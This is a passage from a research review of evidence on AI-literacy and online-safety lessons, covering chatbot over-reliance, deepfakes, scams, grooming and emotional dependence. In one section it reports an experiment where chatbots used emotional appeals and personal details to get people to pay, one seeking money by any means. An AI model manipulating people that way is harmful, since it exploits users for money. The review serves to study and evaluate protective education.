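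Rejecting a good prompt also seems to have harmed the taught pupils' work less. Untaught pupils gave worse final answers when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they kept it, but taught pupils did not. Clerc and colleagues suggest that untaught pupils did not know which information to keep. Something similar could happen to the Estonian pupils outside the trial if they learned to doubt ChatGPT without learning what to do instead.

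### How secure are the French results?

Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable rather than assigning pupils at random, so the study is a quasi-experiment. The groups gave similar answers to a questionnaire about AI beforehand, but the researchers did not measure their science ability. The 40 untaught pupils could have come from as few as two classes, so one good science teacher might explain part of the difference. The analysis accounted for each pupil attempting several problems but not for pupils sharing a class, so the p values are probably too low.

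Twenty-seven pupils, about a quarter of those who attended the workshop, missed the test because of the end-of-year timetable. The paper gives no matching figure for untaught pupils, so we can't tell whether absence changed both groups in the same way. The researchers excluded another 19 pupils for not finishing all six problems. Asking follow-up questions takes time, and if taught pupils were more likely to run out of it, excluding them would have made the workshop look more effective than it was.

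The difference in scores, 1.1 points out of 20 (an effect size of about 0.3), would be the easiest result to overturn. Clerc and colleagues used a test that compares the ranking of pupils' scores, because the scores were not normally distributed. Comparing the averages gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 2.4 points, which includes zero. The taught pupils averaged only 11.4, even with a chatbot to help them. The researchers warn that the result is not evidence of lasting learning.

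The test also resembled the workshop. The topics were different, but in both cases pupils judged whether a prompt written by someone else was good enough. At home they write their own prompts, and they haven't just spent two hours being reminded to be critical. Clerc and colleagues acknowledge this difference, but argue that pupils will need to be able to judge answers and ask follow-up questions whoever writes the prompt.

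### Practice may not be the reason

The two studies can't establish that practice works and reading doesn't, although this may be true. The workshop was about 35 times as long as the extra reading in Estonia. It also had an instructor and group discussion, and its pupils were three to five years younger. Any of these differences could have affected the results.

The tasks were also very different. An Estonian pupil had to find the flaw in a finished solution to a puzzle that many pupils couldn't solve, while a French pupil who noticed that a prompt was missing something could fix it by typing another sentence. Strictly speaking, accepting a vague prompt isn't over-reliance, because the pupil has not yet accepted a false answer.

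The French and Estonian results do not clearly conflict. French pupils accepted vague prompts 15 percentage points less often after the workshop, and the Estonian range for the change in accepting wrong answers includes a fall that large. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which reading a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance, though with a different AI system.

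A fair comparison would randomly assign some classes to two hours of reading and discussion and others to two hours of practice, then give all of them the same tasks. Some of those tasks should be ones the chatbot usually gets right, so that pupils cannot do well just by distrusting it.

### Feeling literate

Most evaluations of AI lessons still ask pupils to rate themselves, and the French study gives a good reason not to rely on those ratings. Pupils completed a questionnaire about AI, covering how much they trusted it and how useful and easy they found it. Their answers had almost no correlation with their final scores (0.01) and did not predict how they handled the prompts or the chatbot's responses. The workshop also hardly changed their answers. Clerc and colleagues note that nobody had validated the questionnaire for this age group, so a better one might be more informative.

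Confidence can also rise faster than skill. In *Learning to Use AI for Learning*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) taught secondary pupils to write prompts and had an AI system mark each attempt. In the first of their two studies, with 111 pupils and no control group, pupils became significantly more confident about using AI to learn. Of the four prompt-writing skills the researchers tracked from the first exercise to the last, pupils clearly improved at only one, giving the chatbot background information. They were already good at the other three, so their confidence may have been justified, but it doesn't measure how much they learned.

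An Australian evaluation has a similar gap. In *AI Literacy, Safety Awareness, and STEM Career Aspirations of Australian Secondary Students* (Bergh, Vassar and colleagues, 2026), pupils at three schools answered surveys before and after one-day workshops run by Day of AI Australia, a programme that employs two of the researchers. Afterwards, pupils rated their knowledge of AI and their confidence in using it more highly, and more of them recognised that Netflix uses AI (66%, up from 38%). The study had no control group, and because the surveys were anonymous, the researchers could not match each pupil's answers from before and after the workshop.

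The same survey covered deepfakes, images, videos or recordings faked or altered with AI to show someone doing or saying something they didn't. Before the workshops, 18.5% of pupils said they had shared deepfakes, 7.3% had made them, and 6.8% had been the subject of one. Only 34.1% felt confident about what to do if that happened to them. A safety lesson might address these problems, but Bergh and colleagues report no figures for them after the workshops. A survey on the same afternoon could have shown whether more pupils knew what to do, though not whether they shared fewer deepfakes.

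People who know more about AI may be worse at judging their own work with it. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes research led by Aalto University in Finland. In one study, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law-school admission test. They scored about three points higher than people normally do, but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people found the same pattern.

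The researchers did not teach anyone, so this does not show that AI lessons make people overconfident. Confident people may rate themselves as more AI-literate, or may already take more interest in AI. There was no sign of overconfidence in the Estonian trial, where the taught pupils were about as sure of their answers as the control group (3.58 and 3.67 out of 5). But the text they were given described ChatGPT's failures, and a lesson that mainly shows pupils how to get more out of a chatbot could have a different effect.

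A further problem with questions about trust is that younger children may not mean what researchers mean by "trustworthy". In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), learners aged 8 to 18 built chatbots in workshops with no control group. Some of the younger learners deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots did what their makers had intended. If a lesson changed how such a child rated a chatbot, researchers could not easily tell whether the child had become more careful.

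### Scams and faked images, tested on adults

The controlled studies that come closest to measuring deception tested adults. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American adults to a 15-minute interactive lesson or, as an active control, a video about the history of AI. In the lesson, people played the part of a language model in training by predicting the next word, imitating sample answers and choosing the responses that would earn a reward. Some examples showed how a chatbot can use emotional appeals and personal details to persuade.

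Each of the 274 people then chatted with one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and the third recommended a hotel. People who had taken the lesson were less likely to do what the chatbot asked or recommended, with an odds ratio of 0.58 across the three. In the control group, 32.4% agreed to pay the chatbot that named no cause. If the same odds ratio applied to that chatbot, the lesson would have reduced the share to about 22%.

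A reduction of that size would be valuable, but the evidence for it is thin. The 95% range for the odds ratio is 0.34 to 0.99, which only just excludes 1, the value for no effect. The researchers had too few participants to establish an effect for the scam alone, and they told everyone that no real money would change hands. They also tested people straight after the lesson, whereas a real scam attempt would usually come later.

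The lesson also reduced donations to the charity and bookings of the recommended hotel, so people may have become more resistant to chatbots in general, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge. They find some hope in the hotel results, because people who took the lesson rated that chatbot as more truthful than the control group did. This suggests that they weren't hostile to chatbots, but it doesn't show that they could tell a scam from an honest request. People's ratings of their own AI literacy rose, but those ratings did not predict who gave in to the chatbots. As in France, the lesson may have changed behaviour through something the questionnaire didn't measure.

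Lessons on fake images have a better record on discernment. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons in a randomised experiment with 1,200 American adults:

- written tips on errors to look for, such as inconsistent lighting
- the same tips with example images
- a game of finding the errors
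- practice at sorting real images from fakes, with feedback but no tips
- an explanation of how AI generates images

The lessons improved people's ability to identify fakes by up to 13 percentage points without making them doubt real photographs. Geissler and colleagues describe earlier research in which tips on spotting fakes also led people to reject more genuine images, but this result shows that teaching people about AI does not have to have that effect. It is unknown whether the result would hold for 13-year-olds, or how long the tips will stay useful as image generators improve.

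### Trials that have not reported results

Several larger trials with young people are under way or have recently finished. Their entries in the American Economic Association's trial registry include no results.

In *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, Zeyang Chen and colleagues (2026) planned a 45-minute lesson for Chinese pupils in grades 7 and 8, aged roughly 12 to 14. They will offer small rewards for checking facts in AI-generated material, which measures checking better than asking pupils whether they do it. The three-month follow-up could show whether any benefit lasts beyond the first few days. But the entry lists 60 classrooms in one place and 50 in another, where the lesson also appears as an "Anti-Fraud Module". Part of the text may come from the entry for *Calibrating Trust*, a trial of fraud lessons that also involves researchers from Peking University.

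*Learning to evaluate generative AI advice* (Xiong, 2026) describes a completed trial with Chinese vocational students that is a closer successor to the Estonian trial. Two groups practised making career decisions with an AI system, and one of them also learned a five-step procedure for making those decisions. Both groups then judged ten pieces of AI advice, some sound and others containing factual errors, missing constraints or too little information. Students scored a point only if they responded suitably to the advice, reached a suitable judgement and explained it, so they could not do well by rejecting everything.

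Xiong registered the trial only after collecting the data, so readers can't check whether the main outcomes were chosen in advance. Also, 114 of the 120 students who learned the procedure completed this test, compared with 103 of the 120 who had only the AI system. If the missing students were weaker than the rest, the AI-only group's score would be too high, and the procedure's benefit would look smaller than it was.

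| Trial | Planned or actual sample | Lesson | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeyang Chen and colleagues | About 3,000 pupils in China | 45 minutes on working with AI | Checking AI content, asking for reasons, creativity, attitudes |
| *Calibrating Trust* | About 2,500 pupils in China | 45 minutes on digital fraud | Checking information, trust in others |
| Xiong | 480 vocational students in China | Four sessions of 45 minutes | Decisions without AI, appropriate reliance on AI advice |
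| Chen, Hu and Liu (2026) | About 500 students | Using AI for emotional support | Students' reported feelings, grades |
| *Using Generative AI Well* (2026) | School pupils in Switzerland | Brief training in responsible and effective use | Apprenticeship applications, mock interviews, next steps after school |

Another Chinese trial, *Promoting Middle School Students' Ethical Awareness of AI*, randomly assigned a workshop among 1,500 pupils. The conference abstract from April 2026 gives no estimate of the workshop's effect. It reports only that preliminary findings from pupils and a head teacher suggest a "critical need" for such workshops, which supports running the trial but doesn't show that the workshop works. The trial's outcome is awareness, which is near the bottom of the ladder.

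None of these trials includes exposure to abuse among its main outcomes. As of December 2026, no controlled study of AI lessons appears to have reported whether the lessons protect young people from deception, abuse or emotional dependence on chatbots.

*Guiding Adolescents’ Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support* is the trial most closely related to emotional dependence on AI, and is due to run until the end of 2027. The researchers, two of them at the University of Hong Kong, are teaching students how to use AI when they have mental-health difficulties, and will follow them for several months. The trial's entry lists only four classes for about 500 students. If the researchers assign whole classes rather than individual students, four is far too few to separate the effect of the lessons from ordinary differences between classes.

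The planned outcomes could also miss dependence on chatbots. A student who feels better from talking to a chatbot every evening would count as a success, even if they had stopped confiding in friends. To detect dependence, the researchers would need to ask how much time students spend with chatbots, whether they see other people less, and how they cope when the chatbot is unavailable.

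## Which features the successful programmes share

Until the AI trials have results, anyone designing an AI lesson has to decide which parts of older programmes are worth copying. The table compares the main programmes described so far. Its last column gives the highest rung of the outcome ladder on which researchers found an effect, even an uncertain one.

| Programme | Dose | Practice | Who taught | Target | Last measurement | Highest rung |
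|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-SAFE | Five lessons of 40 minutes | Little; teachers often lectured | Teachers and police | Online safety in general | Nine months after the first survey | Confidence |
| ThinkUKnow, Australia | One talk of 60 to 90 minutes | Questions and answers | Police | Online safety in general | Same day | Intentions |
| Be Internet Awesome | Five lessons, four games | Games, some role-play | School staff | Online safety in general | 6 to 12 weeks after the lessons | Confidence |
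| Media Heroes, long version | About ten sessions of 90 minutes | Role-play, mock trial | Trained teachers | Cyberbullying | Six months after the lessons | Behaviour |
| Cyber Friendly Schools | Whole-school programme; teachers delivered a third | Pupil leaders helped start activities | Teachers | Cyberbullying | Two years after the first survey | Exposure to harm, first year only |
| Spanish grooming lesson | One lesson of 40 minutes | Writing advice to another pupil | Computer | Sexualised contact with adults | Six months after the lesson | Behaviour, uncertain |
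| Bihar misinformation course | Four lessons of 90 minutes | Role-play, homework | Specially hired teachers | Believing and sharing rumours | Four months after the lessons | Behaviour (pupils said they checked facts more) |
| Dutch phishing lesson | One lesson of 40 minutes | Judging sample messages | Presenter | Phishing | 16 weeks after the lesson | Knowledge |
| SoMe | Four lessons of 50 minutes | Replying to unkind comments | Trained visitors | Body image and dieting | 12 months after the first survey | No reliable effect |
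| Growing up without violence, Brazil | Each school decided | Varied | Two trained teachers per school | Sexual abuse and exploitation | Four months after the first survey | No effect |
| French chatbot workshop | One session of two hours | Testing and improving prompts | Instructor | Questioning a chatbot | Two days after the workshop | Behaviour, in a classroom task |
| Estonian text on ChatGPT | About four minutes of reading | None | None | Over-reliance | Same session | No clear benefit |

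Every programme that changed pupils' behaviour or exposure to harm focused on one problem, while the three general safety courses changed only confidence or intentions. A course with a single lesson on each danger may not have time to change what pupils do about any of them.

The last column also depends on what researchers chose to measure. For example, the ThinkUKnow trial could not have shown a change in behaviour. Alderman and colleagues called for new trials that measure behaviour over the long term.

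### What 31 meta-analyses found

In *A Systematic Review of Effective Youth Prevention Education*, Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2014) of the University of New Hampshire looked for shared features across 31 meta-analyses of programmes for young people, each covering 68 studies on average. Their search covered 11 kinds of problem, including drug use, violence and skin cancer, but not online safety. For each feature, they counted the meta-analyses in which programmes with it did significantly better, significantly worse or about the same.

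| Feature | Meta-analyses | Better | No difference | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning, compared with lectures | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0 |
| Several sessions, compared with one | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| More than about 12 sessions, compared with fewer | 8 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Parents take part | 7 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Narrow target, compared with a broad one | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Homework | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Booster sessions | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
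| Pupils lead or help to lead | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Specialists lead | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Teachers or other school staff lead | 15 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Police lead | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Active learning, such as role-play and group problem-solving, has the clearest support. Twelve meta-analyses favour it, but several cover smoking or drug education and probably include some of the same trials, so they are not all independent. Counting meta-analyses also gives a tiny advantage the same weight as a large one.

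Adding a second session to a programme seems to matter more than adding a thirteenth. A narrow focus stood out in the first table, but the evidence here is inconsistent, with one meta-analysis supporting it and one not.

Ordinary teachers would give most AI literacy lessons, so it is a concern that they get weaker results than specialists. Jones and colleagues suggest that specialists may do better because they follow the programme more closely. If so, training and supervising teachers could remove much of the difference.

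The researchers turned these results into a five-part checklist, Known Elements of Effective Prevention: structured lessons, a focus on skills, active learning, an adequate dose, and extra chances to learn through homework or booster sessions. The evidence for the fifth element is thin. One meta-analysis of programmes against depression supports homework, and one on smoking supports booster sessions.

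### How internet-safety lessons scored

*A Content Analysis of Youth Internet Safety Programs* (Jones, Mitchell and Walsh, 2014) examined 33 lessons from four American curricula: i-SAFE, iKeepSafe, NetSmartz and Web Wise Kids. It recorded the main messages of all 33 but scored only 16 on the checklist. Those 16 taught middle- and high-school pupils about online predators, sexting or cyberbullying.

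| Checklist item | Lessons that met it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Structured lesson | 16 |
| Aims to teach a skill | 2 |
| Gives research linking that skill to less harm | 0 |
| Role-play | 1 |
| Open discussion | 14 |
| Enough sessions on one topic | 0 |
| Homework or booster sessions | 0 |

Some lessons had inventive exercises, such as answering letters to an imaginary advice column. But pupils mostly used them to repeat the lesson's points and had little chance to practise handling a problem of their own.

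Police talks had the same faults. In *Evaluation of Internet Child Safety Materials Used by ICAC Task Forces*, Jones, Mitchell and Walsh (2012) asked 91 presenters from American police units that investigate internet crimes against children to describe their most recent talk. 86% had given a single session, and only 7% had used role-play. The researchers point out that police officers rarely train as teachers, have little time for a course of several lessons, and tend to stress crime and punishment.

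The content was a problem too, because more practice won't help if what pupils practise doesn't protect them. The two most common messages were to tell a trusted adult about trouble online (22 of the 33 lessons) and not to share personal information (21). In the content analysis, Jones and colleagues question the reasoning behind both. The pupils who get into trouble online are often those who already find it hard to talk to their parents, and earlier research suggested that sharing personal information was not in itself a risk factor. The advice to "think before you click" is based on the assumption that pupils get into trouble by acting on impulse, but a pupil who sends a cruel message may be angry and mean it.

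The researchers scored teaching materials but did not check whether pupils did better after lessons with higher scores, so a low score doesn't prove that a lesson failed. The i-SAFE trial found no change in behaviour, which is consistent with the checklist, but one trial is weak support for it.

### The World Health Organization's list

WHO's 2022 review gives a longer list. Lisa Jones, the lead author of the New Hampshire studies, was one of the review's five authors, so the overlap between the two lists does not independently confirm either. These are the components that concern how schools organise a programme, along with practised help-seeking.

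| Component | Evidence that WHO gives | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sessions | Reviews commonly find that more lessons and reminders work better | No clear best number |
| Role-play and work with other pupils | Reviews consistently favour it, including reviews of cyberbullying programmes | Programmes that use it often differ in other ways |
| Whole-school involvement | Programmes do better with support from school leaders, school-wide policies and staff training | Comes mainly from work on bullying and violence |
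| Parental involvement | Many reviews stress it, usually through homework and suggested activities | Few parents attend information evenings, which have not proved effective |
| Practised help-seeking | Several studies found that programmes increased help-seeking and reduced stigma | Few studies, mostly about other problems |

The New Hampshire counts are less favourable to parental involvement than WHO's account. Only two of seven meta-analyses found a clear benefit. In the one where programmes with parents did worse, the researchers concluded that such programmes were harder to deliver properly. "Parental involvement" can mean sending home an activity or training parents to help run the course, so there may be no single answer to whether it helps.

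To learn to seek help, pupils identify adults they trust, work on obstacles such as embarrassment, and practise recognising problems that call for help. Be Internet Awesome included practice in recognising these problems, but requests for help did not clearly increase.

Some of WHO's evidence describes successful programmes without comparing them with unsuccessful ones. For example, WHO reports that successful cyberbullying programmes typically lasted 22 weeks, but this supports longer programmes only if the unsuccessful ones were shorter. Nearly 80% of evidence-based safety programmes teach assertiveness, but ineffective programmes may teach it just as often.

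Programme designers seem to have followed much of this advice. WHO examined 56 well-developed programmes from around the world and found that 93% included skills practice and 85% had interactive group activities. Only 35% had materials for the whole school. These figures describe what the programmes offered, and teachers who are short of time may still skip activities such as role-play.

### Fifteen programmes and 18 techniques

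*A systematic review of school‐based interventions to promote digital resilience in children* (Halliwell and colleagues, February 2026) covers 15 programmes. Digital resilience means being able to recognise online risks, manage them and recover from bad experiences. The researchers checked each programme for the 93 behaviour-change techniques on a standard list from health psychology and found 18 of them.

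The most common feature was practising the behaviour, for example by responding to an invented online situation (12 programmes). Instructions and demonstrations each appeared in 11 programmes, and nine used a credible source, such as a teacher or an older pupil. Only one programme gave pupils feedback on their behaviour, and none had them set goals, although both techniques have worked in other fields.

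This coding can't show why programmes succeed, because 14 of the 15 had some success by the review's standard, which leaves only one to compare them with. Two of the three techniques that programme used also appeared in successful programmes, and Halliwell and colleagues concluded that no technique can guarantee success by itself.

The standard for success was also low, because a programme could meet it by improving one of several outcomes, and many outcomes were pupils' ratings of themselves. Seven of the 15 programmes had no control group, including all three with the highest quality score (80%). The scoring tool applies different standards to each study design, so a study without a control group can still score highly.

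One result in the review goes against the pattern in the first table. In a Vietnamese trial of general online-safety lessons with 1,399 pupils, pupils who took the lessons were less likely than the control group to report opening links from strangers or accepting friend requests from people they hadn't met. A general course can therefore change at least what pupils say they do.

Halliwell and colleagues recommend more support from other pupils, but the evidence is mixed. In a British study in which older primary pupils taught younger ones, both groups learned more about protecting their personal information, but only the older pupils became more aware of online risks and better informed about handling cyberbullying. Children may benefit more from preparing a lesson than from listening to one given by a slightly older child.

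### Programmes that don't fit

The Spanish grooming lesson may have changed how pupils responded to adults, even though it fell short of the checklist. Pupils took it alone in a single session, with no role-play, homework or part for parents. The result is too tentative to overturn the advice against single sessions, but it suggests that the checklist may define practice too narrowly, because the pupils wrote advice to someone their own age, much like the advice-column exercises that the New Hampshire researchers thought insufficient.

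Be Internet Awesome fits the checklist far better, with structured lessons, discussion and some role-play, but behaviour did not clearly improve. A defender of the checklist could argue that each lesson covered a different topic, so pupils were taught too little about each one.

The poor results of SoMe, the programme that Gordon and colleagues tested, are harder to attribute to missing features, because it used trained teachers, included practice and spent several lessons on one subject. It lacked booster sessions, but these are among the least tested items on the checklist.

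The checklist is hard to test because "adequate dose" has no fixed number. After seeing the results, a supporter can find something missing from almost any programme that failed and enough good features in almost any that succeeded. A fair test would require researchers to score programmes against the checklist before they knew the results.

### Why comparing programmes can't isolate a feature

Programmes with one good feature tend to have others. A team with enough money to write role-plays, for example, can usually afford to train teachers too. If researchers compared 40 programmes, role-play could therefore be more common among the successful ones even if teacher training made success likely and role-play had no effect.

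| | Programmes with role-play | Programmes with lectures |
|---|---|---|
| Trained teachers | 12 of 15 succeed | 4 of 5 succeed |
| Untrained teachers | 1 of 5 succeeds | 3 of 15 succeed |
| All | 13 of 20 succeed | 7 of 20 succeed |

Within each row, role-play makes no difference. Programmes with trained teachers succeed 80% of the time and those without succeed 20% of the time, whether or not they use role-play. Role-play seems to raise the overall success rate from 35% to 65% because programmes that use it are more likely to have trained teachers. The researchers could discover this because they recorded the training. They could not have detected the influence of a feature that nobody recorded, such as a head teacher's enthusiasm. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that many of the features in their review are correlated, and that further research must establish which ones cause the improvement.

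The programmes in this section's first table differ in even more ways. Media Heroes used role-play, had trained teachers, provided 15 hours of lessons and addressed a harm that pupils did to each other. Any of these could explain why it did better than i-SAFE, and a dozen programmes are too few to separate their effects.

A trial that varies one feature avoids this problem. Researchers could write one lesson on refusing requests for intimate pictures and randomly assign classes either to rehearse a refusal or to discuss one for the same number of minutes, with equally trained teachers. Any later difference in behaviour between the groups would be due to rehearsal or chance. Even if rehearsal helped pupils refuse requests, it might not help them spot a fake email.

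Such trials are rare partly because they must be large. Researchers need about 400 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect size of 0.2. If rehearsal accounts for half of that effect, they need about 1,600 pupils in each group to detect the difference of 0.1 that it makes. If they assign whole classes instead of individual pupils, they need about 3,500 pupils, or 140 classes, in each group, assuming that classes have 25 pupils and that differences between classes account for 5% of the variation in outcomes.

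A smaller Belgian study, of 974 pupils, came close to this design. Vanderhoven and colleagues, whose work Halliwell and colleagues describe, compared a control group with two versions of a lesson about social networks, one in which pupils reflected individually and one in which they learned together. Only individual reflection improved pupils' attitudes and reported behaviour towards risky contacts. The two versions' true effects may be similar, so this doesn't prove that working alone is better. But it doesn't support WHO's advice that pupils should work together, and it may help explain how pupils could benefit from a grooming lesson they took alone.

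### Fear and unintended effects

Early internet-safety talks often tried to frighten pupils. In the 2012 evaluation, Jones and colleagues found no extreme scare tactics in the four curricula, but they did find subtler ones. Some materials defined sexting broadly enough to include sexual text messages, then mentioned that young people had ended up on sex-offender registers for sexting. The researchers also objected to quoting the highest available figures for victims. Pupils may disbelieve such figures or conclude that the behaviour is normal.

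The New Hampshire researchers wrote in 2014 that studies had repeatedly shown frightening assemblies to be ineffective. In 2022, WHO was less critical of the use of fear, writing that "blanket claims about its lack of efficacy are no longer warranted". Newer reviews had found that some appeals to fear do change behaviour. But WHO found little guidance on how to use them with young people.

Warnings can also lose pupils' trust by contradicting their experience. More than half of the programmes WHO checked told pupils never to meet an online friend in person. Yet in surveys covering 19 countries, 16% of children aged 9 to 16 had done so in the past year. Of those, 70% were happy about the meeting, 22% felt neutral and 3% were fairly or very upset. A pupil who has enjoyed meeting a friend from an online game may take the teacher's next warning less seriously, even if it is about an adult who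 wants a secret relationship.

Serious harm from prevention lessons seems uncommon. WHO cites a review of more than 1,100 controlled trials on young people's problems that found practically no negative outcomes. But WHO also mentions a programme on online sexual abuse after which risky behaviour increased. Evaluators can also miss harms they don't look for.

One such harm is that victims may stay silent. More than half of the programmes that WHO checked for messages on sexting warned pupils that making a sexual image of themselves could be a crime. The warning may stop some pupils from making one, but it may also stop a girl whose boyfriend has shared her picture from telling anyone, because she thinks she would be confessing. Only 45% of programmes told victims that they were not to blame. If an evaluation counted only how many pupils sent pictures, the warning could look like a success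 even if it had kept victims quiet.

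## Which AI harms lessons could reduce, and what else could

Even a well-designed lesson can reduce a harm only as far as pupils' own decisions affect it. The table compares five AI harms on this basis.

| Harm | Whose decisions cause it | Nearest tested programme | What AI changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance on wrong answers | The pupil who accepts the answer and the company that displays it | AI lessons in Estonia and France | Errors are fluent and have no visible author |
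| Emotional dependence on chatbots | The company that designs the chatbot and the pupil who keeps returning | SoMe, on body image | The product answers back, at any hour |
| Sexual images of classmates | The classmate who makes or shares them and the company behind the app | Cyberbullying programmes | The victim need not have sent anyone a picture |
| Fraud and grooming | The offender | Dutch phishing lesson, Spanish grooming lesson | One offender can keep up many convincing conversations |
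| Convincing false content | Its maker, and everyone who passes it on | Bihar misinformation course | Anyone can make fake evidence cheaply |

### Wrong answers

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17, of whom 86% used AI. Of those users, 85% had used it for schoolwork and 57% for information or advice about their health or body. Among daily users, 27% would ask a chatbot a health question before asking any person.

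These figures show only how often children could be misled. The survey's test of understanding doesn't show how often they actually are, either. Only 35% of the children gave the official answer, that AI cannot tell true from false. But a child who chose the other answer was not plainly wrong, because a good chatbot can tell whether most everyday claims are true, though not reliably.

Lessons can probably influence reliance on a chatbot's wrong answers more directly than the other four harms, because a pupil usually decides whether to act on an answer. Schools seem to put more effort into preventing cheating than into teaching pupils to judge accuracy. In the survey, 73% of children had heard from school what they should and shouldn't use AI for in schoolwork, but only 51% had heard how to tell whether its information was accurate. The first trials suggest that a warning alone may make pupils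 reject correct answers, while practice may help them question a chatbot usefully.

Companies also affect how often pupils have to make that decision. Three-quarters of the children had come across AI summaries in search results, which can appear without anyone asking for them.

### Chatbots as confidants

Estimates of how many young people confide in chatbots depend on the question asked. A Pew Research Center survey found that 12% of American teenagers used them for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). Common Sense Media found that 37% of AI users aged 9 to 17 had discussed feelings or personal problems with AI at least once, but only 13% did so every week.

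People can confide in a chatbot without depending on it. One in five AI users, and 42% of daily users, said it would be hard to go without AI for a month, but some may have meant that they rely on it for homework. Among those who had discussed their feelings with AI, a quarter sometimes felt it understood them better than most people do, which is a better sign of attachment.

Most teenagers don't seem to be replacing their friends with AI. In a 2025 survey, 80% of those who used AI companions spent more time with real friends than with the companions, and 67% found talking to AI less satisfying than talking to people, according to Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025). The children most at risk may be a lonely minority. In the 2026 survey, 14% of children who often felt lonely would turn to a chatbot first to discuss their feelings, compared with 3% of those who hardly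 ever or never felt lonely. Common Sense Media acknowledges it can't tell whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI.

The results from SoMe, the closest programme tested, are discouraging, as its lessons on edited pictures did not make pupils happier with their bodies. Similarly, a pupil who knows that a chatbot has no feelings may still find it comforting, and explaining how a language model works doesn't give a lonely child anyone else to talk to. Lessons on making friends might help more, but they wouldn't be lessons about AI.

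Lessons may also come too late. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* reports that younger teenagers trust companions significantly more than older ones do.

### Fake images of classmates

About 7% of pupils in Bergh and colleagues' survey of three Australian schools had made deepfakes, and about as many had been the subject of one. The questions covered all kinds of deepfakes, so the figures for sexual images alone would be lower. Three schools are also too few to represent Australia as a whole.

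The usual advice not to send intimate pictures doesn't protect a girl whose classmate uses an app to turn her school portrait into one. A useful lesson would have to persuade people who might make such an image not to do it, and their friends not to pass it on. Cyberbullying programmes already try to do both, and they reduce bullying a little, so they are a better model than lessons about privacy.

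The benefit of cyberbullying programmes may not carry over fully to fake nudes. These programmes usually count repeated acts, so a pupil who insults someone twice a month instead of four times has improved, but a single fake nude can reach the whole year group in an afternoon. Schools also need to tell victims whom to contact and that they are not to blame, which could limit the damage even if it prevented no images.

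### Fraud and grooming

*Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026), a medical-journal editorial, cites a study of children aged 10 to 15 done for the Australian government. In that study, about 14% of those who used social media had experienced grooming behaviour. The figure doesn't separate out cases in which the offender used AI.

An adult offender can use a language model to write in a 13-year-old's slang, in almost any language, for as long as a conversation lasts, so his writing need no longer reveal his age. AI tools also let fraudsters write a faultless email that appears to come from a bank, or copy a parent's voice for a phone call.

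Offenders' aims have changed less. They still ask for money, a password, a picture, a meeting or a secret. Lessons could teach pupils to recognise the request rather than work out who is making it. A pupil who always rings a parent back on a known number before sending money doesn't need to judge whether the voice was real. The Spanish grooming lesson may have helped pupils respond more safely to adults' requests, but the evidence is tentative and none of it involved AI.

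### False content

Nearly a fifth of the pupils in the Australian survey had shared a deepfake. Some probably knew it was fake and thought it was funny, so the figure measures how widely deepfakes spread rather than how many pupils they fool. Many children now have the skills to make deepfakes too, as 41% of those in Common Sense Media's survey had used an AI image or video generator.

The best evidence that lessons can help comes from a trial in Bihar, where pupils were still better at judging claims four months after the course. Most of them heard rumours by word of mouth. AI can support the same rumours with photographs, fake doctors and invented references, and the trial did not test whether pupils could resist rumours presented this way. A pupil who declines to share a rumour also protects other people.

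### Lessons that go out of date

An AI lesson can become outdated within a year or two. Current chatbots rarely make mistakes as crude as the negative weight in the Estonian trial, so a lesson built around such examples prepares pupils for errors they won't often see.

Rarer errors are harder to catch, partly because checking seldom finds one. Suppose a lesson leaves a pupil doubting 60% of a chatbot's wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. The table shows the results over 1,000 answers as the chatbot improves.

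| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers doubted | Right answers doubted | Share of doubts that are justified | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | 60% | 80 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | 24% | 20 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | 6% | 4 |

Most of the pupil's doubts are justified with the worst chatbot, but about 19 in 20 are unfounded with the best, and a sensible pupil may well stop checking. But the pupil also accepts far fewer wrong answers from the best chatbot, so a better chatbot can protect pupils more than the lesson does. That benefit would shrink if the remaining errors were harder to spot, or if pupils began trusting the chatbot with more serious questions.

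Visual clues can become misleading as image software improves. Suppose half the images a pupil sees are fake, and odd lighting appears in 80% of the fakes and 5% of the real photographs. An image with normal lighting then has a 17% chance of being fake. If newer software leaves the flaw in only 10% of fakes, that chance rises to 49%. A pupil who still trusts normal lighting will be falsely reassured by 90% of the fakes. The tips that helped American adults spot fakes included looking for inconsistent lighting, so they could fail in this way.

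Some of the advice in the Dutch phishing lesson will stay useful longer than the rest. Spelling mistakes are a poor clue now that anyone can have a chatbot correct an email. The sender's address and the real destination of a link are still worth checking, because fluent writing doesn't change them.

Because AI changes quickly, habits such as checking the source should stay useful longer than lists of flaws in AI-generated content. The Bihar pupils learned to check sources and were later able to judge political claims that had not existed during the course. But a picture forwarded in a group chat may have no source to check, and a fraudster can use AI to create a plausible one.

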